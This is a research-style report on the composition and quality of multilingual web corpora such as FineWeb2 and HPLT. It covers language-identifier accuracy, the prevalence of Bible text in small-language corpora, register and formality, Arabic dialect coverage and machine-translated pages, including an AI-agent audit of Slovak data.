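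The method used to choose FineWeb2's settings can't be applied to smaller languages. Even the short training runs used 29 billion tokens, and scoring the models requires reliable tests in each language. The team tried 197 tests in the nine languages it studied and kept 84. Smaller languages have few tests or none. The settings for the great majority of languages in FineWeb2 are therefore extrapolated from much larger languages, and the only direct way to check them is for someone who knows the language to read the pages.

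### How well do identifiers work on web text?

In January 2026 Ortiz Suarez and colleagues published CommonLID, a dataset for testing language identifiers on the kind of text found in a web crawl. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, marked which lines of web pages were in their own languages. The dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, of which 78 have more than 100 lines and four have only one.

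The team tested eight identifiers. The table below gives their F1 scores, which combine how much of a language a tool finds with how often its label is right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each language counts equally. The last column gives scores on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, for comparison.

| Tool | Languages covered, out of 109 | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all 109 | FLORES+, covered languages |
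|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| fastText (Meta's translation project) | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| OpenLID | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86.2 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 67.9 |

Every tool scores lower on lines of web text than on clean sentences, and the three that do best on clean sentences lose about 20 points or more. GlotLID covers the most languages. CLD2, an older program from Google, is more accurate on the languages it covers, but it leaves out 41 of the 109.

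Part of the drop comes from how the tools were tested. FLORES+ has a different and larger set of languages, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. If volunteers labelled a line as both Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, the team kept both versions, and no tool can get both right. The team also had to match the tools' different language codes automatically, which can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

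Another limitation probably inflates the scores. Random web pages are rarely in languages such as Acehnese, so the team used existing identifiers to pick pages for volunteers to check. The test therefore leaves out genuine pages that no identifier recognises. Some volunteers at the team's online events could barely take part because the tools had found so few pages in their languages. The programs that picked the pages included GlotLID, OpenLID and a version of fastText, which could bias the comparison between tools in either direction.

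CLD3 sorted the pages for mC4, a version of OpenLID sorted those for HPLT 2, and GlotLID version 3 sorted those for FineWeb2, though the test used GlotLID version 4. None of the three reaches 70 on the web lines, even for the languages it covers. These scores don't mean that about a third of each corpus is in the wrong language, because the corpora label whole pages, which are easier than single lines, and discard pages with low confidence scores. Large languages, which hold most of the text, are also far less affected by false alarms. Small languages are affected much more, and CommonLID understates how many false alarms a crawl produces for them because it has thousands of lines of some languages that are very rare on the web.

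For many of the smallest languages, researchers can't test how accurate the language labels are, because the only available text is religious and GlotLID was trained on it. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages, but Ortiz Suarez and colleagues don't think this score is strong evidence of how well it handles other kinds of page.

Large language models could identify languages instead, but the ones tested did worse. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 91.8 on 76 widely covered languages, just behind GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages it scored 66.6, against 90.6 for GlotLID. These scores combine all the study's test sets, including Bible text, which favours GlotLID. Even if newer models have caught up, running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

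### An audit of the Slovak pages

Slovak is in the middle of the range. It has five million speakers, a large close relative in Czech, and more than 26 million documents in FineWeb2. In October 2026, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search those documents for systematic faults. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could count and group all the documents but read only 300 per run. Its instructions named no faults or neighbouring languages. For each fault, it had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents. A native speaker then judged samples of each rule's matches, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

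Three runs, each costing less than three dollars, produced seven rules for four kinds of fault. The largest is a content farm, a network of websites full of machine-generated pages. It accounts for 1.4 million documents (5.3% of the Slovak corpus) and about 1.4 billion words (12.3%), two and a half times as many words as FineWeb2 has in Swahili. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak pages in one 2023 crawl. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from it to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 random pages.

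None of FineWeb2's filters could have isolated the farm. The farm's pages had an average confidence score of 0.98, because the text looks like Slovak, and they were not near-copies of one another. Even much stricter limits on confidence and duplication would have let 87% of the farm through.

Czech pages under the Slovak label were a much smaller problem. One rule flagged 0.12% of the corpus as Czech and another flagged 0.17% as a mixture of the two languages. The speaker confirmed about half of the first sample and four-fifths of the second. Such a small share is to be expected, because Slovak has so many genuine pages that the mislabelled ones make up little of the total. The word-list filter never ran on Slovak because its contamination score was below the 10% cut-off.

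The agent may not be essential. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents at a time, chosen by simple rules. Having it read those with low confidence scores led to four confirmed faults for about a dollar, more than any single run of the agent found. Unlike the simpler method, the agent could measure how common a fault is in the whole corpus. Both methods depend on a person who reads the language, and the audit had only one, who judged 255 documents. Nobody has shown that either would work for a language such as Gilaki, where most documents are wrong and the model may perform poorly in the language.

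### What model builders keep

Most teams that train models filter the corpus again, but usually not for small languages. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, filtered FineWeb2 to create FineWeb2-HQ. For each language, they gathered up to 80,000 examples of well-structured, informative text, such as exam questions and conversations with assistants, and the same number of random FineWeb2 pages. They trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, used it to score every page in the language and kept the highest-scoring pages. A model trained on these pages matched one trained on ordinary FineWeb2 on a test of general knowledge after as little as 15% of the training text.

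Messmer and colleagues did this for only 20 languages. They explain that the number of documents falls quickly further down the list, so a strict filter would leave too little to train on. The 20 include Danish, Greek and Hungarian, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Size can't have been the only criterion, because Korean, Romanian and Ukrainian were also left out, though each has more documents than Danish in FineWeb2's table.

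Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities, builds on this selection. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the training data in languages other than English. The team used FineWeb2-HQ for the 20 large languages and FineWeb2, with no further quality checks, for the rest. It filtered out toxic text in only nine languages, all of them large.

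The team did shrink the other languages, though. In the first stages of training, it kept only the third of the text that the classifier rated highest in the 20 large languages, such as Danish. It also cut every other language to a third, so that the 20 would not fall behind in volume, but it chose those documents at random. The random cut removed good and bad pages alike. If 27% of the pages labelled as Gilaki are really in Gilaki, the share will be about the same after the cut, with a third as many genuine pages. A language with 90 documents in FineWeb2 would have had about 30 left.

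## Why is the text for most small languages religious?

For most small languages, the few dozen or few hundred documents that pass this filtering are mainly Bible pages. Penedo and colleagues looked through FineWeb2's text in more than 500 languages and found that many of the corpora contained almost nothing but Bible and Wikipedia pages.

### FineWeb2's audit

In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs (about 70%), more than half of the documents come from the same 43 websites. Of these, 39 are Bible websites and four belong to the Wikipedia family (Wikipedia, Wikimedia, Wikisource and Wiktionary). The Bible websites range from large online libraries to small regional ones for Papua New Guinea, Myanmar and the Torres Strait. Most of the text from the 43 websites is Bible content, and Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the documents in most languages. To find these websites,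 the FineWeb2 team calculated each website's share of the documents in each low-resource language, averaged the shares across languages, and labelled the top websites by hand.

The team counted documents, so a long chapter of Genesis counts the same as a 60-word encyclopedia stub, and the share in words could be quite different. It also labeled whole websites rather than individual texts. A magazine article on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website counts as Bible content whatever its subject, while a psalm on a parish's own website doesn't. Because the team looked for websites with text in many languages, it would rarely have caught a religious website in only one.

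Many pairs have fewer than 20 documents, so a dozen pages can decide whether a language counts as mostly religious. But tiny corpora can't explain the whole result. Even if all 642 pairs with 100 documents or fewer were mostly Bible or Wikipedia, another 678 pairs would have to be as well, which is over half of the pairs with more than 100 documents. The typical corpus size also fits this. The typical FineWeb2 pair has a few hundred documents, and one translation of the New Testament makes about 260, because Bible websites usually give each of its 260 chapters its own page.

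But these corpora make up very little of FineWeb2. The 1,394 pairs with at most 1,000 documents can't total more than 1.4 million documents, less than 0.03% of the dataset. Alastruey and colleagues are right that religious text is over-represented when each language counts equally. The audit doesn't show that FineWeb2 as a whole is unusually religious, because nobody applied it to the total volume of text.

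An audit of another web corpus, MADLAD-400, found a weaker version of the pattern. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) reports that the MADLAD-400 team checked a preliminary version covering 498 languages and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them (28%), Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 and Latter-day Saints text in two. The Bible figure is far below FineWeb2's 70%. The two audits used different criteria, but one would also expect a lower figure from a corpus that covers fewer very small languages.

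### Where the supply comes from

In some languages, missionaries wrote the first text of any kind. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English* (Vashai and Maiti, 2026) describes the case of Tangkhul, a language spoken by 150,000 to 200,000 people, mostly in Manipur in northeast India. The missionary William Pettigrew first put it in writing in 1897, in a primer that used Latin letters. Vashai and Maiti found no public parallel data for Tangkhul, so they built its first large parallel corpus, with 38,336 sentence pairs. About four-fifths of the pairs, roughly 31,000, are Bible verses, which is about as many as a complete Protestant Bible contains. The rest are stories and conversations.

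Hutchinson traces the wider supply of religious text to the Protestant commitment to preaching in languages that ordinary people understand, which spread around the world with European colonialism. The Bible now exists in more than 2,000 languages. SIL International, a US-based Bible translation organisation, also builds tools that academic linguists rely on, partly because universities gave little credit for making them. But SIL is least likely to work on the most endangered languages, which helps explain why some languages lack even a Bible.

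*The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include several SIL staff, reports that Bible translation is still under way in more than 3,000 languages with very little text. Translators often begin with the Gospel of Mark and finish the New Testament before turning to the Old, so many translations are incomplete. About a quarter of the translations in the eBible corpus are in languages of Papua New Guinea. If other Bible collections have a similar mix, that would explain why New Guinean languages were overrepresented in the Bible corpus that this report compared with Glottolog earlier.

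Scripture is also unusually easy to turn into parallel data. For most translated books, software has to match sentences between versions, and it makes mistakes. Bible translations already have numbered verses. The eBible corpus stores each translation as a file of 41,899 lines, one per verse, with a separate index that gives the book, chapter and verse for each line. Line 1 is Genesis 1:1 in every file. Because all the files follow the same index, any two can be matched line by line, so text in 833 languages yields up to 346,528 language pairs.

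Verse numbering varies slightly between translations, so Åkerman and colleagues had to convert translations from six numbering traditions, among them English, Russian Orthodox and Vulgate, to a common one. Some translators also merge several verses into one passage. The corpus puts that passage on the first verse's line and marks the lines for the other verses as part of the same range.

Many Bible translations are under copyright, although researchers have often described the Bible as a public-domain text, which is true of old translations. In *Targum*, Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl (2026) gathered 651 copies of New Testament translations in five European languages from online libraries and an existing corpus. They classed 349 as copyrighted, 237 as public domain and 65 as openly licensed. All 1,009 translations in the eBible corpus are free to copy, but only 84 are in the public domain, and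 699 have licences that forbid both commercial use and altered versions. It isn't settled whether training a commercial model counts as a use that these licences forbid.

### The main collections

The first multilingual Bible corpora were small. One from 1999 covered 13 languages, and another from 2015 covered 100. Larger corpora came from research on comparing languages as well as on translation.

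| Collection | Published | Size | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Bible Corpus | 2014 | more than 1,000 languages | still maintained, and larger than at first |
| JW300 | 2019 | about 300 languages, around 100,000 sentences each | researchers may no longer use it |
| Johns Hopkins University Bible Corpus | 2020 | more than 1,600 languages, 4,000 translations | no longer public |
| eBible corpus | 2023 | 833 languages, 1,009 translations | public |

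Outsiders can no longer obtain the largest collection. The one Åkerman and colleagues built has only about half as many languages, in large part because it uses translations whose licences allow redistribution.

JW300 is a corpus of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, most of it from the magazines *Awake!* and *The Watchtower* rather than the Bible. Its prose was therefore modern, and at around 100,000 sentences per language it was several times the size of a Bible. Masakhane, a grassroots project for African language technology, trained translation models on it until 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright. According to Hutchinson, Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused.

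The refusal matters most for languages with few alternatives. Lakew, Negri and Turchi (2020), in *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, collected all the parallel data they could find between English and five East African languages. Their test sentences for Tigrinya and Oromo came entirely from JW300. However, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website is one of the 39 on FineWeb2's list, so text crawled from it remains in a corpus that anyone can download.

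### The loop in the tools

The Bible also shapes which web pages language identification software recognises. For *GlotLID*, the language identifier that FineWeb2 later used, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) looked for training text with trustworthy language labels. They generally avoided web crawls because earlier corpora had so many labelling errors. Instead they used Wikipedia, news, storybooks, volunteer translations and religious text, including the Parallel Bible Corpus and Jehovah's Witnesses publications. For a language without a Wikipedia or a news website, this policy often left only scripture.

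Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025), in *ConLID*, counted how often that happened in a later version of the training data. That version has 2,099 labels, 161 of them for undetermined languages. Of the other 1,938 labels, 1,254 (65%) have only Bible text, 512 have Bible text and other kinds, and 172 have no Bible text.

A language identifier trained on Bible text in a small language learns the letter sequences in that language's words for "begat" and "wilderness", but not those in its words for "mobile phone" or "goalkeeper". It may reject a page about football, or assign it to a related language with more varied training text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's 200-language translation project, describes how a classifier confuses the kind of text with the language when the available kinds of text differ from one language to another. Bible pages in a larger language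 can also be mislabeled as a small related language.

Several of FineWeb2's later filters are also based on the same training text, especially for languages without a Wikipedia. If a language's only training text is the Bible, a page may therefore have to resemble scripture to pass several filters. The stopword filter probably does little harm, because common words such as "and" appear in any kind of writing, but the other filters might do more.

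### Measured or inferred?

Penedo and colleagues attribute the narrow range of their small corpora to both the lack of online text and GlotLID's training data, but they didn't test how much each contributes. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues write that earlier work has shown that GlotLID favours religious text in web data, but the FineWeb2 paper they cite only infers this.

Indirect evidence comes from GlotLID, whose first version had an average F1 score of 94 on held-out text from its own sources and 75 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kargaran and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in the kind of text. In an extreme case, GlotLID did well on its own test text in Tetum, a language spoken in Timor-Leste, but didn't recognise a single line of the Declaration in Tetum. The two averages cover different sets of languages, though, and so do GlotLID's scores on Bible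 verses and web lines in CommonLID.

Foroutan and colleagues came closest to a measurement. They trained a language identifier of the same general kind as GlotLID on only the Bible text in GlotLID's training data, then tested it on several kinds of text. The table gives its F1 scores, with the number of languages in brackets. The columns separate languages with at least 10,000 training sentences from those with fewer.

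| Test text | 10,000 sentences or more | Fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 99.6 (1,400) | 98.8 (368) |
| Government documents | 92.3 (5) | 62.6 (5) |
| Translated encyclopedia-style articles | 89.4 (101) | 83.7 (66) |
| Human rights declaration | 88.5 (246) | 79.6 (83) |
| Stories and books | 85.2 (119) | 76.4 (51) |
| News and Wikipedia | 80.0 (152) | 75.1 (90) |
| Chat logs, scraped web text and machine translation data | 59.3 (202) | 64.3 (104) |

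The language identifier is almost perfect on scripture and worse on everything else, and it does worst on the row closest to ordinary web text. But each row covers different languages, and some rows may contain more pairs that are hard to tell apart. The last row also includes scraped text whose own labels may be wrong, so some of the "errors" there could be correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that an identifier trained only on the Bible handles other writing less well, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy would drop in a real crawl.

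Other results from the same paper suggest that the loss is only partial. Among the languages in the human rights test, 95 had only Bible text in the full training data. An identifier trained on the full data scored 78 on these languages, against 89 across all 360 languages in the test. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that Bible-only training is not the sole cause of poor results. They found that languages with several kinds of training text generally did better, and that a large amount of one kind didn't always help. The Declaration is an easy test in one respect, since it is formal prose with no slang, spelling mistakes or English mixed in.

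They also tried to correct the fault by training the identifier to represent texts in the same language more similarly and texts in different languages less similarly, so that it relies less on subject matter. This raised the score for the 95 Bible-only languages by about two points, so a better training method seems to compensate only slightly for having a single book to learn from.

None of these papers measures how much non-religious text the loop excludes. Doing so would mean taking pages that speakers of a small language found without an identifier, such as a local radio station's website or a school's noticeboard, running GlotLID on them, and comparing the share it rejects with the share of Bible pages it rejects. CommonLID isn't suitable for this because existing identifiers chose the pages that its volunteers checked. Most likely, a real shortage of other text accounts for most of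 the pattern, since missionaries put scripture online in hundreds of languages that have little else there, and the tools make it worse by an unknown amount.

### The Quran and other scriptures

No other religious text is as prominent across so many languages. FineWeb2's list of common websites contains no Quran website, and the MADLAD-400 audit reported no significant amounts of Quran text in any language. FineWeb2 may still contain Quran text, because its list would miss a website that is common in only a few languages.

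The Quran is an important source of parallel data for a few languages. Lakew and colleagues used Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, for Swahili, Amharic and Somali. For Somali, it was one of only three sources in their tests, along with the Bible and TED talk subtitles. Hutchinson compared how language researchers use the two books by reading the top search results in the field's main archive of papers. Of the 88 relevant papers that mentioned the Bible, 48% dealt with Indigenous languages. The 64 that mentioned the Quran were mostly about machine translation and typically used its verses as test sentences.

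Attitudes to translation explain the difference between Christianity and Islam better than the number of believers or a wish to convert others. Islam has about 1.9 billion followers to Christianity's 2.4 billion, and Hutchinson classes both as religions that seek converts. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which describes a Meta speech project that trained on recordings of the New Testament, notes that the Quran was originally not supposed to be translated. Protestant missionaries, by contrast, treated each new language as a reason for a new translation.

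### Languages that escape the pattern

The 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, which include Swahili, Amharic, Icelandic and Welsh, have far too much text for the Bible to be their main source. Central Kurdish has the fewest words of the 80, at 236 million. A complete English Bible has about 800,000 words, so one translation of similar length would make up about a third of one percent of the Central Kurdish corpus. It would take almost 150 different translations to fill half of it. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl found 194 distinct New Testaments in English but only 29 in Polish, which has 73 billion words in FineWeb2. Sermons and other devotional writing could still make up a large share of the text in the 80 languages.

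The religious share should rise gradually as corpora get smaller. The Bible has 1,189 chapters, so at one page per chapter a single translation would make up about an eighth of a corpus of 10,000 documents and more than half of one with 2,000. In languages with several translations, or with many pages from the Jehovah's Witnesses, religious text would make up half of the corpus at a larger size.

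In FineWeb2, 548 pairs do not get most of their documents from the listed websites. At least 345 of these have fewer than 10,000 documents, since only 203 pairs in the whole dataset reach that size. Some of these languages may have newspapers, forums or government websites of their own, but a low Bible share can also come from mislabelled pages. Nearly three-quarters of the pages in the Gilaki corpus are in other languages, so its mix of websites is weak evidence of what people write in Gilaki.

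## Is the text formal, and what kinds of language are missing?

Formality is harder to measure than religious content because it is harder to infer from the website a page comes from. A newspaper's website may publish both court reports and readers' jokes, and a blog may contain a recipe or a legal opinion. The claim that multilingual data is too formal is therefore the least tested, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from software that sorts web pages by register.

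### How software sorts pages by register

The HPLT project labels web pages by register with a classifier from the University of Turku in Finland. The Turku team started from XLM-RoBERTa Large, a neural network already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages, and trained it further on hand-labelled web pages in five languages. The classifier scores each new page on nine main registers and 25 narrower ones, such as news reports within the narrative register. A page gets every label whose score passes a threshold, 0.4 for English, so it can have several labels or none.

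*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* reports that the classifier has an average F1 score of 77 on the five languages it was trained on and 66 on eleven others. It also gives the mix of registers for the English part of HPLT version 2. The examples in the middle column come from a later study that used the same labels.

| Register | Examples | Share of English pages |
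|---|---|---|
| Informational description | wikis, information websites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | advertisements, commercial websites | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | opinion pieces, religious sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | pages translated by software | 3.3% |
| How-to and instructions | recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
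| Lyrical | song lyrics, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| More than one label | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

Forums, opinion and transcribed speech together make up about 12% of the pages, and descriptions and narratives make up 45%. These shares don't establish that the text leans formal, because the labels classify pages by purpose rather than formality. A court report and a travel diary are both narratives, for example. Sermons and film reviews are both labelled opinion, so a small corpus full of sermons would appear rich in opinion.

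### Large and small languages

*HPLT 3.0* extends the register labels to 104 of its almost 200 languages. Narrative is usually the most common register, and most of it is news. In the larger European languages, persuasive text is at least as common, mainly because of pages that describe something in order to sell it. Common phrases in some of the corpora suggest that they also contain pornography and betting pages. Text in the larger European languages is therefore only partly formal.

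The mix also depends on how the builders process the crawl. In version 2, the same two registers were the most common, but blogs and encyclopedia articles were the leading narrower types. Version 3 has far fewer of both. The team thinks this is because it now removes near-copies across all crawls instead of within each one, but some of the change could come from the retrained classifier or the much larger amount of raw data.

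No breakdown by register exists for the smallest languages. Nearly half of the languages in HPLT 3.0 have no register labels, and FineWeb2 has none for any language. Even among the 104 HPLT 3.0 languages with labels, published accuracy figures cover only 16. Researchers know about the small corpora from the websites the text came from. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 corpora, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. It's reasonable to infer from these sources that such a corpus is formal, but this isn't a direct measurement of its register.

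Parallel data has its own bias. The HPLT 2 team examined the most frequent phrases in its parallel corpora, which pair English with 50 other languages. In the larger corpora, these phrases came mostly from hotel pages and legal notices. Web addresses ending in .eu were also much more common than in the single-language corpora. Businesses and public bodies pay for translation, and few people translate their own chat messages, so a system trained on these pairs will see a lot of commercial and legal text.

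### Training models on one register at a time

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) tested how training on different registers affects a model's performance. They used the English part of HPLT version 2 before its final cleaning, because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. They trained twelve models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens. Nine were each trained on one main register, two on narrower types (one on news, the other on descriptions of a thing or person), and one on "hybrid" pages labelled both how-to and informational. The team compared these models with one trained on an unsorted sample, using nine standard tests of general knowledge, science and everyday reasoning.

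Only the model trained on hybrid pages did better than the one trained on the unsorted sample. Descriptions and how-to pages came next, then opinion, whose fourth place surprised the team. Forums, transcribed speech and news did clearly worse, and lyrics, machine translations and advertising came last. According to the paper, the poor result for news conflicts with earlier work by a Norwegian group.

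The averages don't show how much scores varied between tests. The how-to model was among the best at questions about handling physical objects and among the worst at general knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely beat random guessing on the harder science questions.

Myntti and colleagues then mixed the stronger registers in equal parts. Models trained on each of the five mixtures beat one trained on the unsorted sample. Adding opinion to a mixture of hybrid pages, how-to pages and descriptions improved scores a lot, and the resulting model also beat one trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative lowered scores slightly, and adding forums and then transcribed speech lowered them further. But each addition also reduced the share of every other register, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding forum text from the effect of having fewer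 how-to pages.

Formality doesn't predict these results. News did badly even though it is careful, edited prose, and opinion pieces did well even though they are often informal. The tests also limit what the experiment can show about informal language, because they are all multiple-choice questions or similar short tasks, and none checks whether a model can follow a joke or answer a text message. A corpus builder who relied on these scores would throw out forums and interviews without measuring what the model lost. The study covered only English, where the web holds hundreds of billions of tokens of most registers. A language with a few hundred pages has too little text for anyone to choose the best mixture of registers.

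### Why written data leans formal

Part of the bias toward formal text comes from the web itself. Wikipedia, government offices and newspapers publish long pages that any crawler can read. Most everyday writing goes into private messages, which crawlers can't reach, or onto social networks that require an account. Informal language is usually spoken, and speech leaves no text unless someone transcribes it.

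Processing removes some of the informal writing that the crawler finds. When the HPLT 2 team extracted text from web pages, it switched off the option to include readers' comments. It then dropped documents under 500 characters and those whose segments (usually lines or paragraphs) averaged fewer than five words. A long forum thread in which people mostly answer "same here" or "no idea, sorry" would fail the five-word rule. FineWeb2's Wikipedia-based filters also tend to remove informal text.

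Dialect spellings and abbreviations can also keep a page out, because they tend to lower a language identifier's confidence score. HPLT 2 discarded pages that scored below 0.5. For version 3, the team lowercased all text and removed digits and punctuation before identifying its language, which made the identifier more tolerant of non-standard spelling.

There is some evidence that very strict filtering brings no benefit. The HPLT 3.0 team trained three Spanish models on 100 billion tokens each, using the documents with the best quality scores for one, those with the worst for another and a random sample for the third. The worst documents produced a clearly weaker model, but the best ones gave no clear improvement over the random sample. The team suggests that the top documents may be too alike. It saw a similar pattern in French.

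### Arabic, where the home language is mostly missing

Arabic speakers learn a regional dialect at home and Standard Arabic at school. They read and write news, laws and textbooks in Standard Arabic, but use the dialect in everyday conversation. Counting the words of each in a dataset is therefore almost a direct count of its formal and informal Arabic.

In Penedo and colleagues' table of FineWeb2's 80 largest languages, Standard Arabic has 32.8 billion words, Moroccan Arabic 0.84 billion and Egyptian Arabic 0.35 billion. No other Arabic dialect is large enough to appear. Standard Arabic has about 28 times as many words as the two dialects combined. Egyptian Arabic has roughly 100 million speakers, so its corpus holds three or four words per speaker, about the same ratio as for Amharic.

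Even these small dialect counts are too high, at least for Moroccan Arabic. The native speakers' check suggested that only about 4% of the Moroccan Arabic pages are genuine. If that is right, and the genuine pages are as long as the others, FineWeb2 has about 35 million words of Moroccan Arabic, and the ratio of Standard Arabic to the two dialects combined rises to about 86 to one. The team did not audit the Egyptian corpus.

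Errors in the other direction make dialects look scarcer than they are. Some dialect pages must be in the Standard Arabic corpus, since the dialects share most of their letter sequences and much of their vocabulary with Standard Arabic. Others were probably removed. FineWeb2's confidence threshold for Standard Arabic is close to 0.9, one of its strictest, so a dialect page that the identifier labels as Standard Arabic with a confidence of 0.7 is dropped. How many dialect pages were misfiled or removed is unknown.

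HPLT 2 avoids these errors because its language identifier puts all Arabic dialects under one label. The team expected this to make classification more reliable, and it probably does. But the corpus then has no count for any dialect, so its published totals don't show how much of the Arabic text is Moroccan, for example.

Telling Arabic dialects apart is difficult even from recordings. *ADI-20* (2025) presents speech data and models for identifying the dialects of almost all Arabic-speaking countries. The models often confuse neighbouring dialects, such as Jordanian with Lebanese, Palestinian or Syrian, and they confuse Standard Arabic mainly with Algerian, Libyan and Egyptian. Written text is probably harder in one respect, because Arabic spelling normally leaves out short vowels, and with them many of the differences a listener would hear.

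Some writing in Arabic dialects uses the Latin alphabet. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI system, describes tests in which a model converts Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic between Arabic script and Arabizi, an informal spelling in Latin letters. A corpus that keeps only pages in Arabic script will miss text written in Arabizi.

People do write in dialect in public, but mostly in places that the large corpora cover poorly. *ArabicDialectHub* (2026), which describes a platform for learning Arabic dialects, lists a collection of 52 million words from readers' comments on news websites. HPLT 2's extraction settings leave out comments like these. *Jais 3* mentions a set of 540,590 tweets from 18 Arab countries. Volunteers and researchers have also built Atlaset, a Moroccan corpus of more than 155 million tokens. Even if each word took three tokens, Atlaset would have about 50 million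 words, which is more than the estimated amount of genuine Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2 but less than 0.2% of the amount of Standard Arabic there.

### Languages that people mainly speak

When a dialect has millions of speakers online, there is at least some informal text to collect. Many smaller languages have hardly any writing of any kind, so someone has to record them before they can enter a dataset. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes how a government project did this for 42 language varieties in Bangladesh, where about 98% of the population speaks Bengali as a first language.

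The team wrote a list of 475 words, 887 sentences and 862 prompts for conversations and stories. Speakers heard or read the Bengali version and gave the equivalent in their own language. The conversations cover subjects that few web pages in these languages would cover, such as lost cattle, a child with diarrhoea, a bus ticket counter and grocery prices. Sixteen collectors worked with 77 speakers over 90 days, and a different speaker of each language checked that the recordings sounded natural and did not switch into Bengali.

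The corpus contains 85,792 entries, just under 2,000 for a typical language, and about 107 hours of transcribed audio in total. Rengmitcha, which has about six remaining speakers, all over 60, has 1,727 entries and 125 minutes of recordings. The corpus may be the last systematic record anyone makes of a language like that.

The dataset is less useful as training text for a language model. Many of the languages have no standard spelling, so ten linguists spent four months transcribing the recordings in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a system for writing down speech sounds. Each entry pairs that transcription with Bengali and English text. A model could learn from these entries which sounds correspond to "mango", but people don't type messages in phonetic symbols. The conversations were also translated from Bengali prompts, so speakers may have followed Bengali sentence patterns more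 closely than they would at home, although a check by a second speaker should have caught the worst cases.

The recordings suit speech technology better, but there are few of them. Rashid cites earlier research in which speech recognition became much less accurate for languages with under ten hours of transcribed audio, and every language here has under six. The longest recording, 352 minutes, is in Telugu, a major language of India with 891 million words in FineWeb2. The project also recorded the Odia and Urdu spoken by local communities. The 42 varieties therefore include a few that have large corpora elsewhere.

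A language can have a script without its speakers writing much in it. Chak has its own alphabet, and Koda, Kol and Pangkhua also have established writing systems, yet all four are on Bangladesh's list of endangered languages. A corpus builder would find little web text in any of them.

### Pages translated by machine

Some of the apparently well-written text in a corpus is machine-translated. Many websites use software to translate their pages into dozens of languages, and crawlers collect each version as if it were original. Such text may have correct spelling and complete sentences, so it passes filters that reject a badly punctuated forum post, even though it provides little evidence of how people use the language.

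Before identifying languages, the HPLT 2 team removed the machine-translated pages that were easiest to detect by searching each page's code for marks that translation tools leave. Even so, the register classifier labelled 3.3% of the English pages as machine translation. That estimate depends on how well the classifier recognises translated prose, but the published F1 score of 77 is an average over all registers. The estimate also covers only English, which websites more often translate from than into.

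For other languages, the best evidence comes from people reading samples. In HPLT 3.0, fluent speakers checked an average of 348 documents per language in 23 languages and marked those that looked unnatural. These included very obvious machine translation, lists of search keywords and repeated boilerplate, so the results don't show the share that was machine-translated. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

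| Language | Documents that looked unnatural |
|---|---|
| Czech | 24–30% |
| Japanese | 13–23% |
| French | 10–21% |
| German | 5–13% |
| Asturian | 2–8% |
| Yoruba | 0–5% |
| Catalan | 0–1% |

The smaller languages in the check did not have more unnatural text than the larger ones, but the figures depend heavily on the reader. Of two people who checked Czech, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other 1%. The category was also limited to "very obvious" cases, so it would miss fluent machine translation, and the sample did not include most of the world's small languages.

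The Slovak audit shows how hard it is to tell whether fluent text was machine-translated. The AI agent that Šuppa and colleagues used flagged a network of websites with addresses beginning in "slo." for possible machine translation. The network accounted for about 74,000 documents, or 0.28% of the Slovak total. The native speaker found only one defective page in a sample of 14, about the same rate as among random pages. Either the agent was wrong, or the translations were good enough that a reader saw little wrong with them. Judging pages one by one can't distinguish these possibilities, but finding the same page in several languages on the network would be a strong clue that the pages were machine-translated.

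Small Wikipedias are worth checking separately, because machine-made articles could distort both the filters and the text, much as untranslated English articles did in the Dagbani Wikipedia. Wikipedia also directly supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 of the HPLT 2 corpora. Removing copies across crawls cut the number of such corpora to seven in version 3.

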